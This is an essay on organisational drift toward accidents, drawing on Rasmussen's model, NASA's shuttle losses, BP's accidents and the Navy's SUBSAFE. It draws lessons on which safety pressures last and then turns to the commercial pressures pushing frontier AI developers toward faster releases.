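# What could keep AI developers from trading safety for speed

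## What is a counter gradient, and why do safety campaigns fade?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They work under commercial pressure, since a rival may release a model while they are still testing theirs. Several forces could keep them from cutting testing short, including laws, lawsuits, insurers, outside testers, employees who speak up, boards, investors, customers and agreements between competitors. Chemical plants, shipping lines and airlines have faced the same conflict between safety and speed for much longer, and safety scientists have long asked which restraints last and which wear off.

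Much of that work goes back to Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that organisations under competitive pressure drift towards accidents through ordinary work, without anyone deciding to take a large risk. He called a push back towards safety a counter gradient. His example was the safety campaign, which relies on instruction and motivation, and he thought it holds back the drift only while somebody keeps the campaign going.

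### Three boundaries and two gradients

Rasmussen pictured all the workable ways of doing a job as a space. Rules never settle every detail, so workers choose among many methods, and each choice puts the work at some point in the space. Three boundaries enclose it. An organisation that crosses the boundary of economic failure costs too much to survive. If it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload, its staff cannot keep up. If it crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, normal work can end in an accident. An organisation's safety margin is its current distance from this last boundary.

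Managers push work away from economic failure by asking for more output at lower cost, which Rasmussen called a cost gradient. Workers look for easier ways to do the same job, which creates an effort gradient away from overload. Both gradients push work towards the boundary of acceptable performance, because it is the only boundary that neither pushes work away from. Safety researchers call the steady push from cost, competition and deadlines "production pressure".

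Work also varies from day to day for minor reasons. One shift does its checks in a different order, and another skips a check on a busy night. Rasmussen likened this to Brownian movement, the random motion of molecules in a gas. These variations would have no overall direction on their own, but the two gradients make those that save money or effort tend to last, so the whole pattern of work migrates. Once it is close to the boundary, one more ordinary variation is enough to cause an accident.

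Nobody can see exactly where that boundary is, so people act on where they think it is. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a post about the model on the blog Surfing Complexity, points out that Rasmussen therefore drew both the real boundary and the perceived one on his diagram.

### How defences decay unseen

Designers of hazardous plants usually use defence in depth, which means several independent barriers that must all fail before anyone comes to harm. Rasmussen pointed out that if one barrier is out of order, the others still hold and nothing happens. The person who skipped its maintenance gets the saving at once but sees no sign that protection has been lost. Whether the shortcut was safe depends on what people in other departments have done to the other barriers, which the person taking it cannot see. Rasmussen therefore expected layered defences to degenerate systematically over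 time where cost pressure dominates.

Rasmussen illustrated the point with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes a shipyard that added heavy equipment, truck companies that routinely overloaded, excess passengers, a berth that did not suit the ship, managers who pressed for faster turnarounds and a crew with unsafe docking habits. Each party was saving time or money in its own work. He concluded that an accident of this kind is waiting to be triggered, and that if an extra precaution had removed one trigger, another would very likely have caused the accident later.

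In *Why we need new accident models*, the human-factors researcher Dekker traced such a decay through an airline's maintenance schedule. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after the screw mechanism that moved its horizontal tail failed. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. From 1996 greasing was scheduled every eight months, which for Alaska meant about 2,550 flight hours. The interval between checks for wear in the thread also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. These extensions broke no rule, and the regulator agreed to the longer gaps between wear checks.

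Dekker attributes the slide to an imbalance in feedback. The airline can immediately measure the money it saves from a longer maintenance interval but not the loss of safety, and every safe landing seems to confirm that the longer interval was fine. Mechanics did measure the wear, but they weren't required to keep the figures, and even the manufacturer had expressed no interest in them. Nobody plotted the trend, though anyone could have done so on a sheet of paper.

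*Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) names five features of such cases: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to how things started, unruly technology, and the contribution of the protective structure itself. The last goes beyond Rasmussen's picture of decaying barriers. The protective structure is the boards, regulators and shareholders around an organisation, whose rules and approvals can make its workings more opaque. Committees that included regulators helped produce the guidance under which the greasing interval grew. Dekker's financial example is the Gaussian copula, a formula that reduced the joint default risk of a whole pool of mortgages to one number. Banks, rating agencies and financial regulators all used it before the financial crisis, so the overseers missed the same risks as the banks. Adding overseers does not add much protection if they all rely on the same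 measure.

### A push that has to go on

One remedy is to widen the margin with better equipment, but Rasmussen expected people to use up much of the gain. He cited studies showing that drivers with anti-lock brakes had done so. He also warned that a redesign can leave a system less safe than before if it makes the final loss of control more abrupt.

A campaign instead tries to make people more aware of the boundary. Rasmussen granted that this can maintain the margin, and he credited such efforts with much of the safety that industry had already achieved. But he thought the struggle for a good safety culture never ends, because "it only works as long as it acts as a continuous pressure". Each new budget, deadline and competitor renews the cost gradient without anyone having to think about it, whereas a campaign depends on attention that people also need for other things.

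A small calculation gives a feel for the difference. It is an illustration and not Rasmussen's own: he drew his model as a picture and wrote no equations for it, and the units here are arbitrary. Suppose an organisation has a margin of 10 units, and production pressure takes 1 unit a month. Left alone, it reaches the boundary after 10 months. Now management launches a campaign that adds 3 units a month at first and then fades, so that after *t* months it adds 3·exp(−*t*/6). At six months the campaign has about 37% of its initial strength, and at a year about 14%. Adding up the monthly gains and losses gives

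margin after *t* months = 10 − *t* + 18·(1 − exp(−*t*/6)).

For the first six and a half months the campaign outweighs the pressure, and the margin grows to a little over 15. Anyone who evaluated the campaign then would call it a success. After that the pressure is stronger, and the margin shrinks. It is back at 10 after about 17 months, and the organisation crosses the boundary after about 28. The campaign can never add more than 18 units, so it delays the crossing by at most 18 months. To stay within the boundary this way, management would have to relaunch the campaign every year and a half, indefinitely, and it would have to work at full strength each time on people who had already heard its message.

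### Feedback, and what the controller can see

Rasmussen instead wanted organisations to identify the boundaries of safe operation explicitly, make them visible to the people at work, and let those people learn to cope near them. He argued that working close to a visible boundary may be safer than keeping a wide margin that will erode in unpredictable ways. It may also be cheaper, which gives the approach a chance of surviving budget cuts.

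Visibility matters at every level that affects safety. Rasmussen arranged these levels in a hierarchy, with legislators at the top, then regulators and industry associations, then the company, its management and its staff, and the hazardous process at the bottom. Laws, regulations, company policy and plans pass down the hierarchy, while observations, work reports, incident reports and accident analyses pass up it. Each level also faces its own outside stress, from changing politics at the top to fast technological change at the bottom, and the levels react at different speeds. Regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed prescriptions, so legislators in the United States turned to general duties, such as providing a workplace free from recognised hazards, and left the details to companies, which knew their own processes. Critics found this too loose, so governments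 required companies to document how they met these duties and to disclose the documents to the agency and to the people at risk.

Rasmussen treated the whole hierarchy as a control system, much as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, wrote that such a system needs an explicit target level of safety, an observation of the actual level, and a response to the difference. The observation is the weak point. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", Rasmussen wrote in 1997, meaning the way a controller learns the actual state of what it controls. Counting injuries is enough on a building site, but society cannot wait for enough nuclear meltdowns to count, so the controller has to work from a predictive model and check that each separate defence still meets the model's assumptions.

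Incident reports are a poorer substitute than they seem. Dekker recounts that mechanics at Alaska Airlines often greased the jackscrew at night, high up in the basket of a lift truck, through access panels that barely fit one hand. They didn't report this because the job was always like that. He argues that in very safe industries, accidents grow out of normal work that nobody thinks is worth reporting.

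The earlier illustration shows what feedback can do. Replace the campaign with an inspectorate that pushes back each month with a force of 0.2 times the gap between the actual margin and a target of 15. At a margin of 10 the gap is 5 and the force is 1, exactly what production pressure takes, so the margin stays at 10. If a bad quarter knocks it down to 6, the force rises to 1.8 and brings it back. The margin always settles at

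target − (pressure ÷ enforcement strength),

where enforcement strength is the 0.2.

| Case | Pressure per month | Enforcement strength | Margin settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Pressure doubles | 2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Enforcement halves | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Inspectors read the margin 5 units too high | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Pressure doubles and enforcement halves | 2 | 0.1 | −5, past the boundary |

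Unlike a safety campaign, a counter gradient does not fade on its own. It grows stronger as the safety margin shrinks, and nobody has to relaunch it. But the margin always settles short of its target, by an amount that depends on the pressure, the enforcement and how accurately the margin is measured. A company that cannot reduce the pressure on itself may find it easier to improve enforcement and measurement.

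### Shipping, where competition reached the controllers

Rasmussen found roughly this in merchant shipping. He mapped the conflicts between the industry's institutions, based on accidents to supertankers and roll-on/roll-off ferries. On paper, a shipowner faced several counter-pressures. Underwriters could refuse to insure a bad risk. Classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships and certify them against technical standards, could withhold a certificate. National administrations enforced maritime law, and legislators could tighten it.

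In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition neutralised the underwriters and the national administrations. Shipowners influenced the classification societies and cooperated with them, and neither group kept legislators adequately informed. The classification societies also told ship designers too little. Rasmussen's map shows these results but not much of the mechanism. Most likely, an owner who disliked a strict insurer or flag state could switch to a more lenient one, and insurers and flag states could not easily afford to lose business in a slump.

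In the terms of the illustration, a single slump raised the pressure on owners, weakened the enforcement and made the reading that reached legislators unreliable. Even with a reliable reading, as in the bottom row of the table, the organisation still fails. Starting from a margin of 10, it crosses the boundary after about 11 months, hardly later than one with no inspectorate and half the pressure. A counter gradient whose strength depends on the prosperity of those it restrains will tend to fail in hard times, when production pressure is highest.

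### What simulation adds

Morrison and Wears (2021) turned Rasmussen's picture into a system dynamics model, a simulation built from interlocking feedback loops. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Morrison and Wears merged the workload and economic boundaries into one and added a marginal boundary, which is the organisation's own estimate of where danger begins. When work goes past this estimate, alarm rises and the organisation pulls back. But if no accident has followed, the organisation also concludes that the new position was acceptable and moves its estimate closer to the real boundary, so the same position causes less alarm next time. After a period of cheap, accident-free work, the organisation also comes to expect that level of efficiency, and the pressure rises.

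With these loops in place, the simulated organisations drifted as Rasmussen had described in a variety of scenarios, and could end up working at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. Because the modellers built the loops in, the result shows that such habits of learning are enough to produce drift, but not how common they are in real firms. It also suggests that a safety campaign's counter gradient can weaken even while people are paying close attention, because they can draw the wrong lesson from a run of good results.

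Nizar and colleagues extended the model to ships, where managers ashore may not know which shortcuts an overworked crew is taking. They ran it 100 times for each scenario and time span. When the managers saw what the crew actually did, accidents fell by 35% over one simulated year and by 41 to 42% over four, ten and fifteen years. Over fifteen years, the average fell from 13.1 accidents to 7.8. The units are as arbitrary as those in the illustration above, so the percentages are weak evidence about real fleets, but the fall in accidents is consistent with Rasmussen's remark about the measuring channel. Better information did not remove the pressure on the crew, and more than half of the accidents remained.

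### How far to trust the picture

The model is qualitative. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), which applied it to patient safety, calls it descriptive rather than normative, and the model has no rule for how wide a margin should be. It is also hard to refute, because any accident can be attributed to drift, while an organisation without one may not have reached the boundary yet or may have had strong enough counter gradients. The overview *Rasmussen and practical drift* adds that the boundary is fuzzy and can move, for example when new technology arrives, and that major accidents tend to widen margins only for a time.

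Hindsight is the more serious problem. Rasmussen drew on court reports about the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. (The Soviet power station at Chernobyl had no market rivals, so production targets can evidently create as much pressure as competition.) An investigator who starts from an accident will always find departures from procedure. *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports that Dekker himself has said good outcomes may have as many deviations behind them as accidents do. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, holds that variation in work is normally a drift to success, in which people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. The overview replies that drift includes changes in how people perceive risk and set priorities, as well as broken procedures.

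Harsher critics want to drop the idea. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) calls it mystifying and says it disregards engineering design principles, democratic participation and the economic reasons why organisations optimise. The complaint about economics hardly applies to Rasmussen, whose model starts from cost pressure. A polemical blog post, *fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, accuses a study of the 2010 Pike River coal mine disaster of accepting Dekker's premise without question and then making the event fit it. Any case study runs that risk, including Dekker's own. His greasing intervals are better evidence than most because each extension has a date and a number, but he does not compare them with the intervals at airlines whose screws did not fail.

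Some researchers, such as David Woods, accept the pressures but draw the boundary differently. According to Surfing Complexity, Woods describes an envelope with several edges, any of which can lead to an accident. In his account, production pressure makes a system brittle, so it performs badly near an edge, and the remedy is to build the ability to stretch the envelope when surprises come. On this view, an organisation could stay far from every known hazard and still be in danger, because it has cut the spare staff and time it would need for an unknown one.

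A fair test would need someone to record the margin before anyone knows the outcome. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) gives two reasons this is still hard for software. First, many useful signals are shares of a whole, such as the share of effort spent on each task. One share can rise only if another falls, so standard anomaly detection can flag a harmless trade-off as growing risk. Second, the systems change so quickly that a fixed set of measurements goes out of date before the rare accident that would test it.

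## Why did reforms fade after Challenger and Texas City?

NASA and BP each went through a disaster, an official inquiry, reforms and then another disaster. NASA, the US space agency, lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. BP, the oil company, had an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and a well blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. In both cases, the first inquiry listed the changes needed before anyone knew there would be a second accident, so its list is a fairer standard for judging the reforms than one written in hindsight.

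### What NASA had to change after Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had burned past a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, found that the joint had malfunctioned on earlier flights and that managers had come to accept the risk as tolerable. Before the launch, NASA had asked a contractor to prove that flying was unsafe, when it should have asked for proof that it was safe.

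In June 1986 the commission made nine recommendations. It told NASA to redesign the joint under independent supervision and to match the number of flights to its resources, because reliance on the shuttle had created "a relentless pressure" to launch more often. It also wanted a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked. The head of this office would report directly to NASA's administrator. The commission asked for only one progress report, after one year.

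NASA's safety reforms had already faded once before Challenger. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test of the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, Congress created an outside advisory panel and required NASA to set up separate safety offices. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had an extensive safety programme during the moon landings, but that the programme had become ineffective by 1986.

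NASA did much of what the commission asked. It redesigned the joint and did not fly the shuttle again for 32 months. Reagan took commercial satellites off the shuttle, which removed one reason to rush launches. NASA moved control of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to its headquarters in Washington. It also created the safety office and said that the office's head reported directly to the administrator.

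According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), however, the office never got the direct authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who answered to the centre's director. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that these staffs got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. It suggested that most of NASA's safety managers thought central funding would make them independent. NASA had still not introduced central funding when Columbia was lost.

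### The savings began in 1991

Other parts did fade. Flights resumed in September 1988, and by the board's account, NASA announced in early 1991 that it would save 3 to 5% of the shuttle's budget each year for five years. It was reacting to a perception that it had overdone its response to the Rogers Commission, and that many layers of inspection had made the safety programme bloated and costly.

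Outside pressures also grew. The end of the Cold War removed the main political reason for human space flight, and NASA's budget stayed flat while it tried to build a space station. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any overrun on the station had to come out of the human space flight budget. The shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget, so each overrun put its funds at risk. In 1997 alone NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

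| Fiscal year | Shuttle budget ($ million) | Shuttle upgrades ($ million) | NASA staff on the shuttle | Contractors' staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 4,053 | not given | 3,781 | 26,310 |
| 1994 | 3,772 | 455 | 3,324 | 24,214 |
| 1995 | 3,155 | 247 | 2,959 | 22,387 |
| 1996 | 3,144 | 225 | 2,596 | 21,029 |
| 1997 | 2,961 | 216 | 2,195 | 17,281 |
| 1998 | 2,913 | 207 | 1,954 | 16,700 |
| 1999 | 2,998 | 175 | 1,777 | 16,291 |
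| 2000 | 2,984 | 239 | 1,786 | 16,065 |
| 2001 | 3,119 | 289 | 1,759 | 16,253 |
| 2002 | 3,270 | 380 | 1,718 | 15,744 |

The budget column is in each year's dollars. After inflation, the programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade. The contractors' staff also shrank by 40%, while NASA's own shuttle staff, who checked the contractors' work, shrank by 55%. At headquarters, the number of civil servants working on the shuttle fell from 120 to 12.

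It is harder to say whether the cuts made the shuttle unsafe, and the board itself wrote that the question had no straightforward answer. Nobody had been able to say in advance how far NASA could cut safely. A 1994 review called the early reductions a healthy tightening up, and a review in 1994 and 1995 concluded that NASA could remove 5,900 more people without compromising safety. NASA made those cuts in 1996 and 1997, but by 2000 its leaders had decided that the reductions had gone too far, and they began to hire again.

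### Fewer people to check the work

NASA also changed who did the checking. In March 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended that NASA hand operations to a single company, supervise it less closely and shrink its safety organisation "without reducing safety". The advisory panel that Congress had created after the Apollo fire replied in May that calling the shuttle "mature" suggested complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was about to abolish its best protection, a system in which a government team and a contractor team checked each other's work.

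NASA had been managing 86 shuttle contracts with 56 firms. In October 1996 it gave most of the operations work to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. The company could earn no performance fee until it had met a series of safety conditions, but it also kept 35% of any savings it made. In the same year NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, returned control of the programme to Houston, where it had been before Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, argued that this undid a reform that had worked for ten years, and he resigned when Goldin went ahead.

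The board found that merging the contracts made communication harder and replaced close inspection by NASA's own staff with a looser review of the contractor's results, though it found no evidence that the merger by itself had added technical risk. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, government inspection points fell 72%, from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002, while contractor inspections fell 44%. Kennedy cut its government inspections by more than 80%.

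The inspections that remained were also less useful. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers at Kennedy told inspectors to help contractors fix faults and discouraged them from rejecting work, and NASA did not track the faults fixed this way. Inspectors recorded 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections between October 2000 and March 2003, or about one in 7,000. Technicians and inspectors told the board that this figure was not believable. The board thought these weaknesses could contribute to a future accident, though it did not think they had caused the loss of Columbia.

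The safety office could not make up for this. At Johnson, one manager represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters in safety reviews, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Programmes "bought" safety services from the centres, and those with less money bought fewer. After two close calls on a flight in July 1999, a review team warned NASA that the desire to save money was eroding risk management and that managers were treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. It asked NASA to make the safety organisation independent again. The board later reviewed more than 50 earlier reports on NASA and the shuttle, many of which had raised similar concerns.

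### How foam became normal

A piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's external fuel tank during the launch on 16 January 2003 and struck the left wing 81.9 seconds into the flight. The damage caused the shuttle to break up on its return on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts.

The shuttle's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, yet debris damaged the shuttle on every flight. At first engineers took this seriously. If NASA recorded a loss of foam as an "in-flight anomaly", someone had to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Over the years, managers closed these cases by calling foam an accepted risk or saying it was within their experience. In 1992 they launched with a foam case still open for the first time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation accepts a departure from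 its own rules, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

The largest pieces came from a ramp near the front of the tank. The board counted seven losses from the left ramp, including one on Columbia's last flight. Two of the seven went unnoticed at the time. The sixth came in October 2002, when a chunk damaged one of the boosters. This time managers did not record an anomaly. They asked for a study of the cause by December, then moved the deadline past Columbia's planned return, and kept flying.

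NASA's headquarters safety office took part in that decision. It presented an estimate that there was a 99% chance foam would *not* come off the same area. The office had looked only at the 61 flights since the last loss that it knew of, and it had included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam. The estimate most likely came from counting one loss among 122 ramps, which is just under 1%. The board instead counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures of the left ramp, or about 10%, so the safety office had understated the risk tenfold.

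The change at NASA is clearest in how it handled two similar debris strikes. In December 1988, nine weeks after flights resumed, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis during launch. The next day, controllers had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm, and the shuttle returned with 707 dents and one tile missing. In 2003, controllers also learned on the second day of the flight that foam had hit Columbia during launch. Columbia carried no robotic arm on that flight, but engineers asked for pictures of the wing from other sources. Managers declined to request them because they had already decided that foam was a maintenance problem. NASA later concluded that it might have been able to launch Atlantis in time to rescue the crew if managers had known of the damage within the first week.

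Forgetting was only part of the problem. The reforms after Challenger fixed the O-rings but did little to change the habit of reasoning that had excused their faults. Foam had been coming off since the first flight in 1981, and in 1986 the shuttle's programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, described the foam problem to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well NASA managed risk.

### A date in February 2004

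The pressure to launch had returned by then too. In 2001 the space station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House would let it grow further only if its management improved. NASA's plan to regain credibility centred on a flight to deliver a station part called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when NASA chose it, but by late summer 2002 delays meant that NASA would have to launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it.

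Sean O'Keefe, who had succeeded Goldin, got a monthly briefing in which more than half of the slides usually dealt with how many days of slack remained before the Node 2 launch. To recover days, managers scheduled work over the winter holidays, reduced some testing and planned a third shift. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. NASA tracked its schedule margin very well but had no comparable measure of its safety margin. Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the board believed the workforce.

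The schedule for Node 2 affected Columbia even though Columbia was not flying to the station. Delaying the next flight after the October foam loss would have kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and pushed back the launch of Node 2. The board concluded that these consequences appear to have influenced the decision to keep flying. The Rogers Commission had told NASA to set a flight rate that its resources could support. Reagan's decision on satellites had removed the demand that was pushing the rate up in 1986, but demand from the station had replaced it.

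### BP from Texas City to the Gulf of Mexico

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid overflowed from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injuring 180 other people. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, reported in 2007 that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's top managers had weakened safety at the refinery. BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% after it merged with Amoco at the end of 1998, and had asked for another 25% for 2005.

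The Baker Panel, a second inquiry led by the former secretary of state James Baker, also reported in 2007. It concluded that BP had relied on injury rates to judge how safe its refineries were. Those rates mostly reflect slips, falls and cuts. They are a poor measure of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside their pipes and tanks, so a plant can have few injuries for years while the risk of an explosion grows. Similarly, the Columbia board found that NASA's workplace safety programmes were excellent, with posters and cards that let any worker halt a job, but that its system for judging the risk to the shuttle itself was failing.

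In 2005 BP paid a fine of $21.3 million and agreed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, to correct hazards at Texas City. It later appointed an independent expert to monitor its refineries for the board, as the panel had asked, and began to introduce a new management system across the company. But in October 2009 OSHA proposed a further fine of $87.4 million, then the largest in its history, after inspectors counted 270 cases in which BP had not corrected hazards as agreed, and 439 new violations. BP disputed the findings, but paid $50.6 million in 2010 to settle the uncorrected hazards and agreed in 2012 to pay $13 million for most of the new violations.

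Before either settlement, on 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst out of BP's Macondo well and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The presidential commission on the spill found that the project was about six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget. It traced the blowout to a series of decisions by BP, Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton, many of which had saved time or money. It also found that BP had no adequate system for checking how such savings affected overall risk. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean were still focused mainly on injury rates. On the day of the blowout, managers from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

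BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes in 2012 and agreed to pay $4 billion. It later settled civil claims with the federal government and five states for $20.8 billion, and by early 2018 it put its total bill at about $65 billion. That is more than 700 times the fine OSHA had proposed six months before the blowout. Learning from that fine would have cost BP far less, but the smaller sum was also much easier to absorb.

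### Decay, or a lesson that never spread?

One objection to pairing Texas City with Macondo is that refining and offshore drilling are separate businesses, with their own managers, contractors, hazards and regulators. The Baker Panel examined only BP's five US refineries, and in 2010 BP was still extending its new management system to the rest of the company. On this view, Macondo shows that BP failed to spread the lessons of Texas City, but gives little evidence of how long people retain lessons they have learned.

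The objection is largely right about Macondo. It does not apply to the 2009 fine, which involved the same refinery and regulator, and hazards that BP had specifically agreed to remove. But even there, the evidence suggests unfinished reforms more than faded ones. The mistake with injury rates is the clearest link between the accidents. The lesson applied to the whole company, not only its refineries, but BP's drilling business repeated the mistake three years after two public reports had described it.

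NASA is better evidence of decay because the changes there can be dated. Headquarters took control of the programme in 1986 and gave it up in 1996. The inspections existed in 1990 and had mostly gone by 2002. Together, the two cases suggest that "fading" covers several different failures. NASA never gave its safety office independent funding, reversed the move to headquarters, and let inspections dwindle, while BP confined its reforms to one part of the company. Only the decline in inspections looks much like the dying safety campaign in Rasmussen's model.

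### Do organisations forget?

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) looked for forgetting in a larger sample, organisations around the world that launch rockets into orbit. They learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and the lessons from failure faded more slowly. This is more hopeful than the story of the shuttle, but it fits the record of the booster joint, which never failed again in the 110 flights after Challenger.

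In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, a study of drug companies, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argued that a serious error draws a company's attention to safety, and that attention then drifts back to other goals until the next serious error. The two findings are compatible if technical knowledge outlasts attention. A new joint keeps working even if nobody thinks about it, but a sceptical review of each new anomaly needs people willing to spend time on it and annoy their colleagues.

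These cases are also a biased sample, because NASA and BP are well-known examples only because they had second accidents. The sample leaves out organisations whose reforms faded just as much but who were lucky enough to avoid another accident, as well as those whose reforms worked.

The shuttle's long run of safe flights after Challenger could easily have happened without any improvement in safety. After losing a crew in its first 25 flights, the shuttle flew 87 times without losing another between the return to flight and Columbia's last launch. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment put its reliability at between 97 and 99% per flight. At 98%, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row is 0.98 to the power of 87, or about 17%. At 99% it is about 42%. NASA's managers therefore had much less reason for confidence than their record seemed to give them. Similarly, Columbia's loss does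 not prove that the shuttle was more dangerous in 2003 than in 1990. The evidence for decay is in the staffing, the inspections and the treatment of foam, and it would be just as strong if the foam had missed the wing.

### Reforms that survived

Some reforms did last. After Columbia, NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which runs its own tests and analyses of other programmes' problems. Headquarters funds it, so a project manager cannot cut its budget. It outlasted the shuttle, which flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before retiring in 2011. In 2024 it helped investigate thruster faults on Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had taken two astronauts to the space station. NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty, and its administrator, Bill Nelson, cited the mistakes behind the two shuttle losses when explaining the decision.

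The offshore drilling reforms have been less stable. Before 2010, one agency of the Interior Department both collected revenue from oil companies and policed their safety. The department split up the agency, and the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement issued a well-control rule in 2016 with stricter requirements for blowout preventers, the huge valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The Trump administration loosened parts of the rule in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of those parts in 2023. The rule survived, but its strength depended on which administration was in office.

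The US Navy has the longest record of keeping safety reforms in place. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with everyone on board, and within two months the Navy had started SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies that a submarine can keep water out and recover if some gets in. Forty years later the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found SUBSAFE in good order and presented it as a model for NASA. The board also praised Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board chose these programmes because they had succeeded, which biases the sample towards success rather than failure, and the Navy, unlike AI developers, has no commercial rivals. But both programmes faced budgets and deadlines like NASA's, and the board described how they were organised in enough detail to allow a comparison.

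### What makes a pressure last

Comparing the reforms that lasted with those that did not suggests six questions to ask about any pressure meant to keep developers from trading safety for speed. The questions come from a handful of cases, so they are better as a guide to where such a pressure may fail than as a formula.

- *Is its funding secure?* NASA's safety staff lived on money from the programmes they checked, and their numbers fell when those programmes needed savings. SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure.

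- *Is it independent of those it restrains?* Money is only part of this. In the Navy's programmes, the people who owned a technical requirement were not the people who had to meet the schedule, and a programme manager could not waive a requirement without their consent. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body, independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force in a similar way. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with such checks and 14.6% for commercial ones, although the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

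- *Does it have a good measuring channel?* BP counted injuries and NASA counted days until Node 2. Both numbers were accurate, and both were about something other than the danger. Nor can a controller learn much from inspectors who reject one job in 7,000. The measure has to track the hazard itself, and people must be able to report bad news through it without a penalty.

- *Can it stop the work?* In 2002 a task force on the shuttle's future proposed that an independent safety body should hold one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could prevent any flight. NASA had no such body when Columbia flew. It matters, too, what happens when nobody decides anything. When SUBSAFE began, a submarine could not dive to its full depth until the Navy had recertified it, so delay cost the Navy performance. For foam, delay cost NASA nothing, because the shuttle went on flying while the study was late.

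- *Does it press equally on competitors?* A company that pays for safety alone can lose business to one that does not, as shipowners and their insurers found in the 1980s. The well-control rule binds every company that drills in US federal waters, so none of them gains by being the careless one. BP's private promises after Texas City bound only BP. NASA had no rival in launching shuttles, but its safety upgrades competed with the space station for the same money, and the station usually won.

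- *Does it renew itself without a fresh disaster?* The Rogers Commission asked for one report after one year. Naval Reactors instead appoints its director for at least eight years, records the reason for every technical requirement so that successors know what they would be giving up, and trains its people in accidents that happened to others. Between 1996 and 2003 it taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its staff. Senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session.

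## What pushes AI developers towards speed, and have their own limits held?

Production pressure on frontier developers starts with money. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Compared with the previous quarter, revenue rose by 47% but operating costs rose by 65%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic probably has to keep growing fast to afford it.

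Customers can switch to a newer model quickly, and developers release new ones often. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Google upgraded one mode of Gemini 3 on the 12th of that month and released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose sales to a model released during that month. Developers also compete for the same researchers, many of whom want to work on the most capable systems, so a company that falls behind risks losing staff as well as customers.

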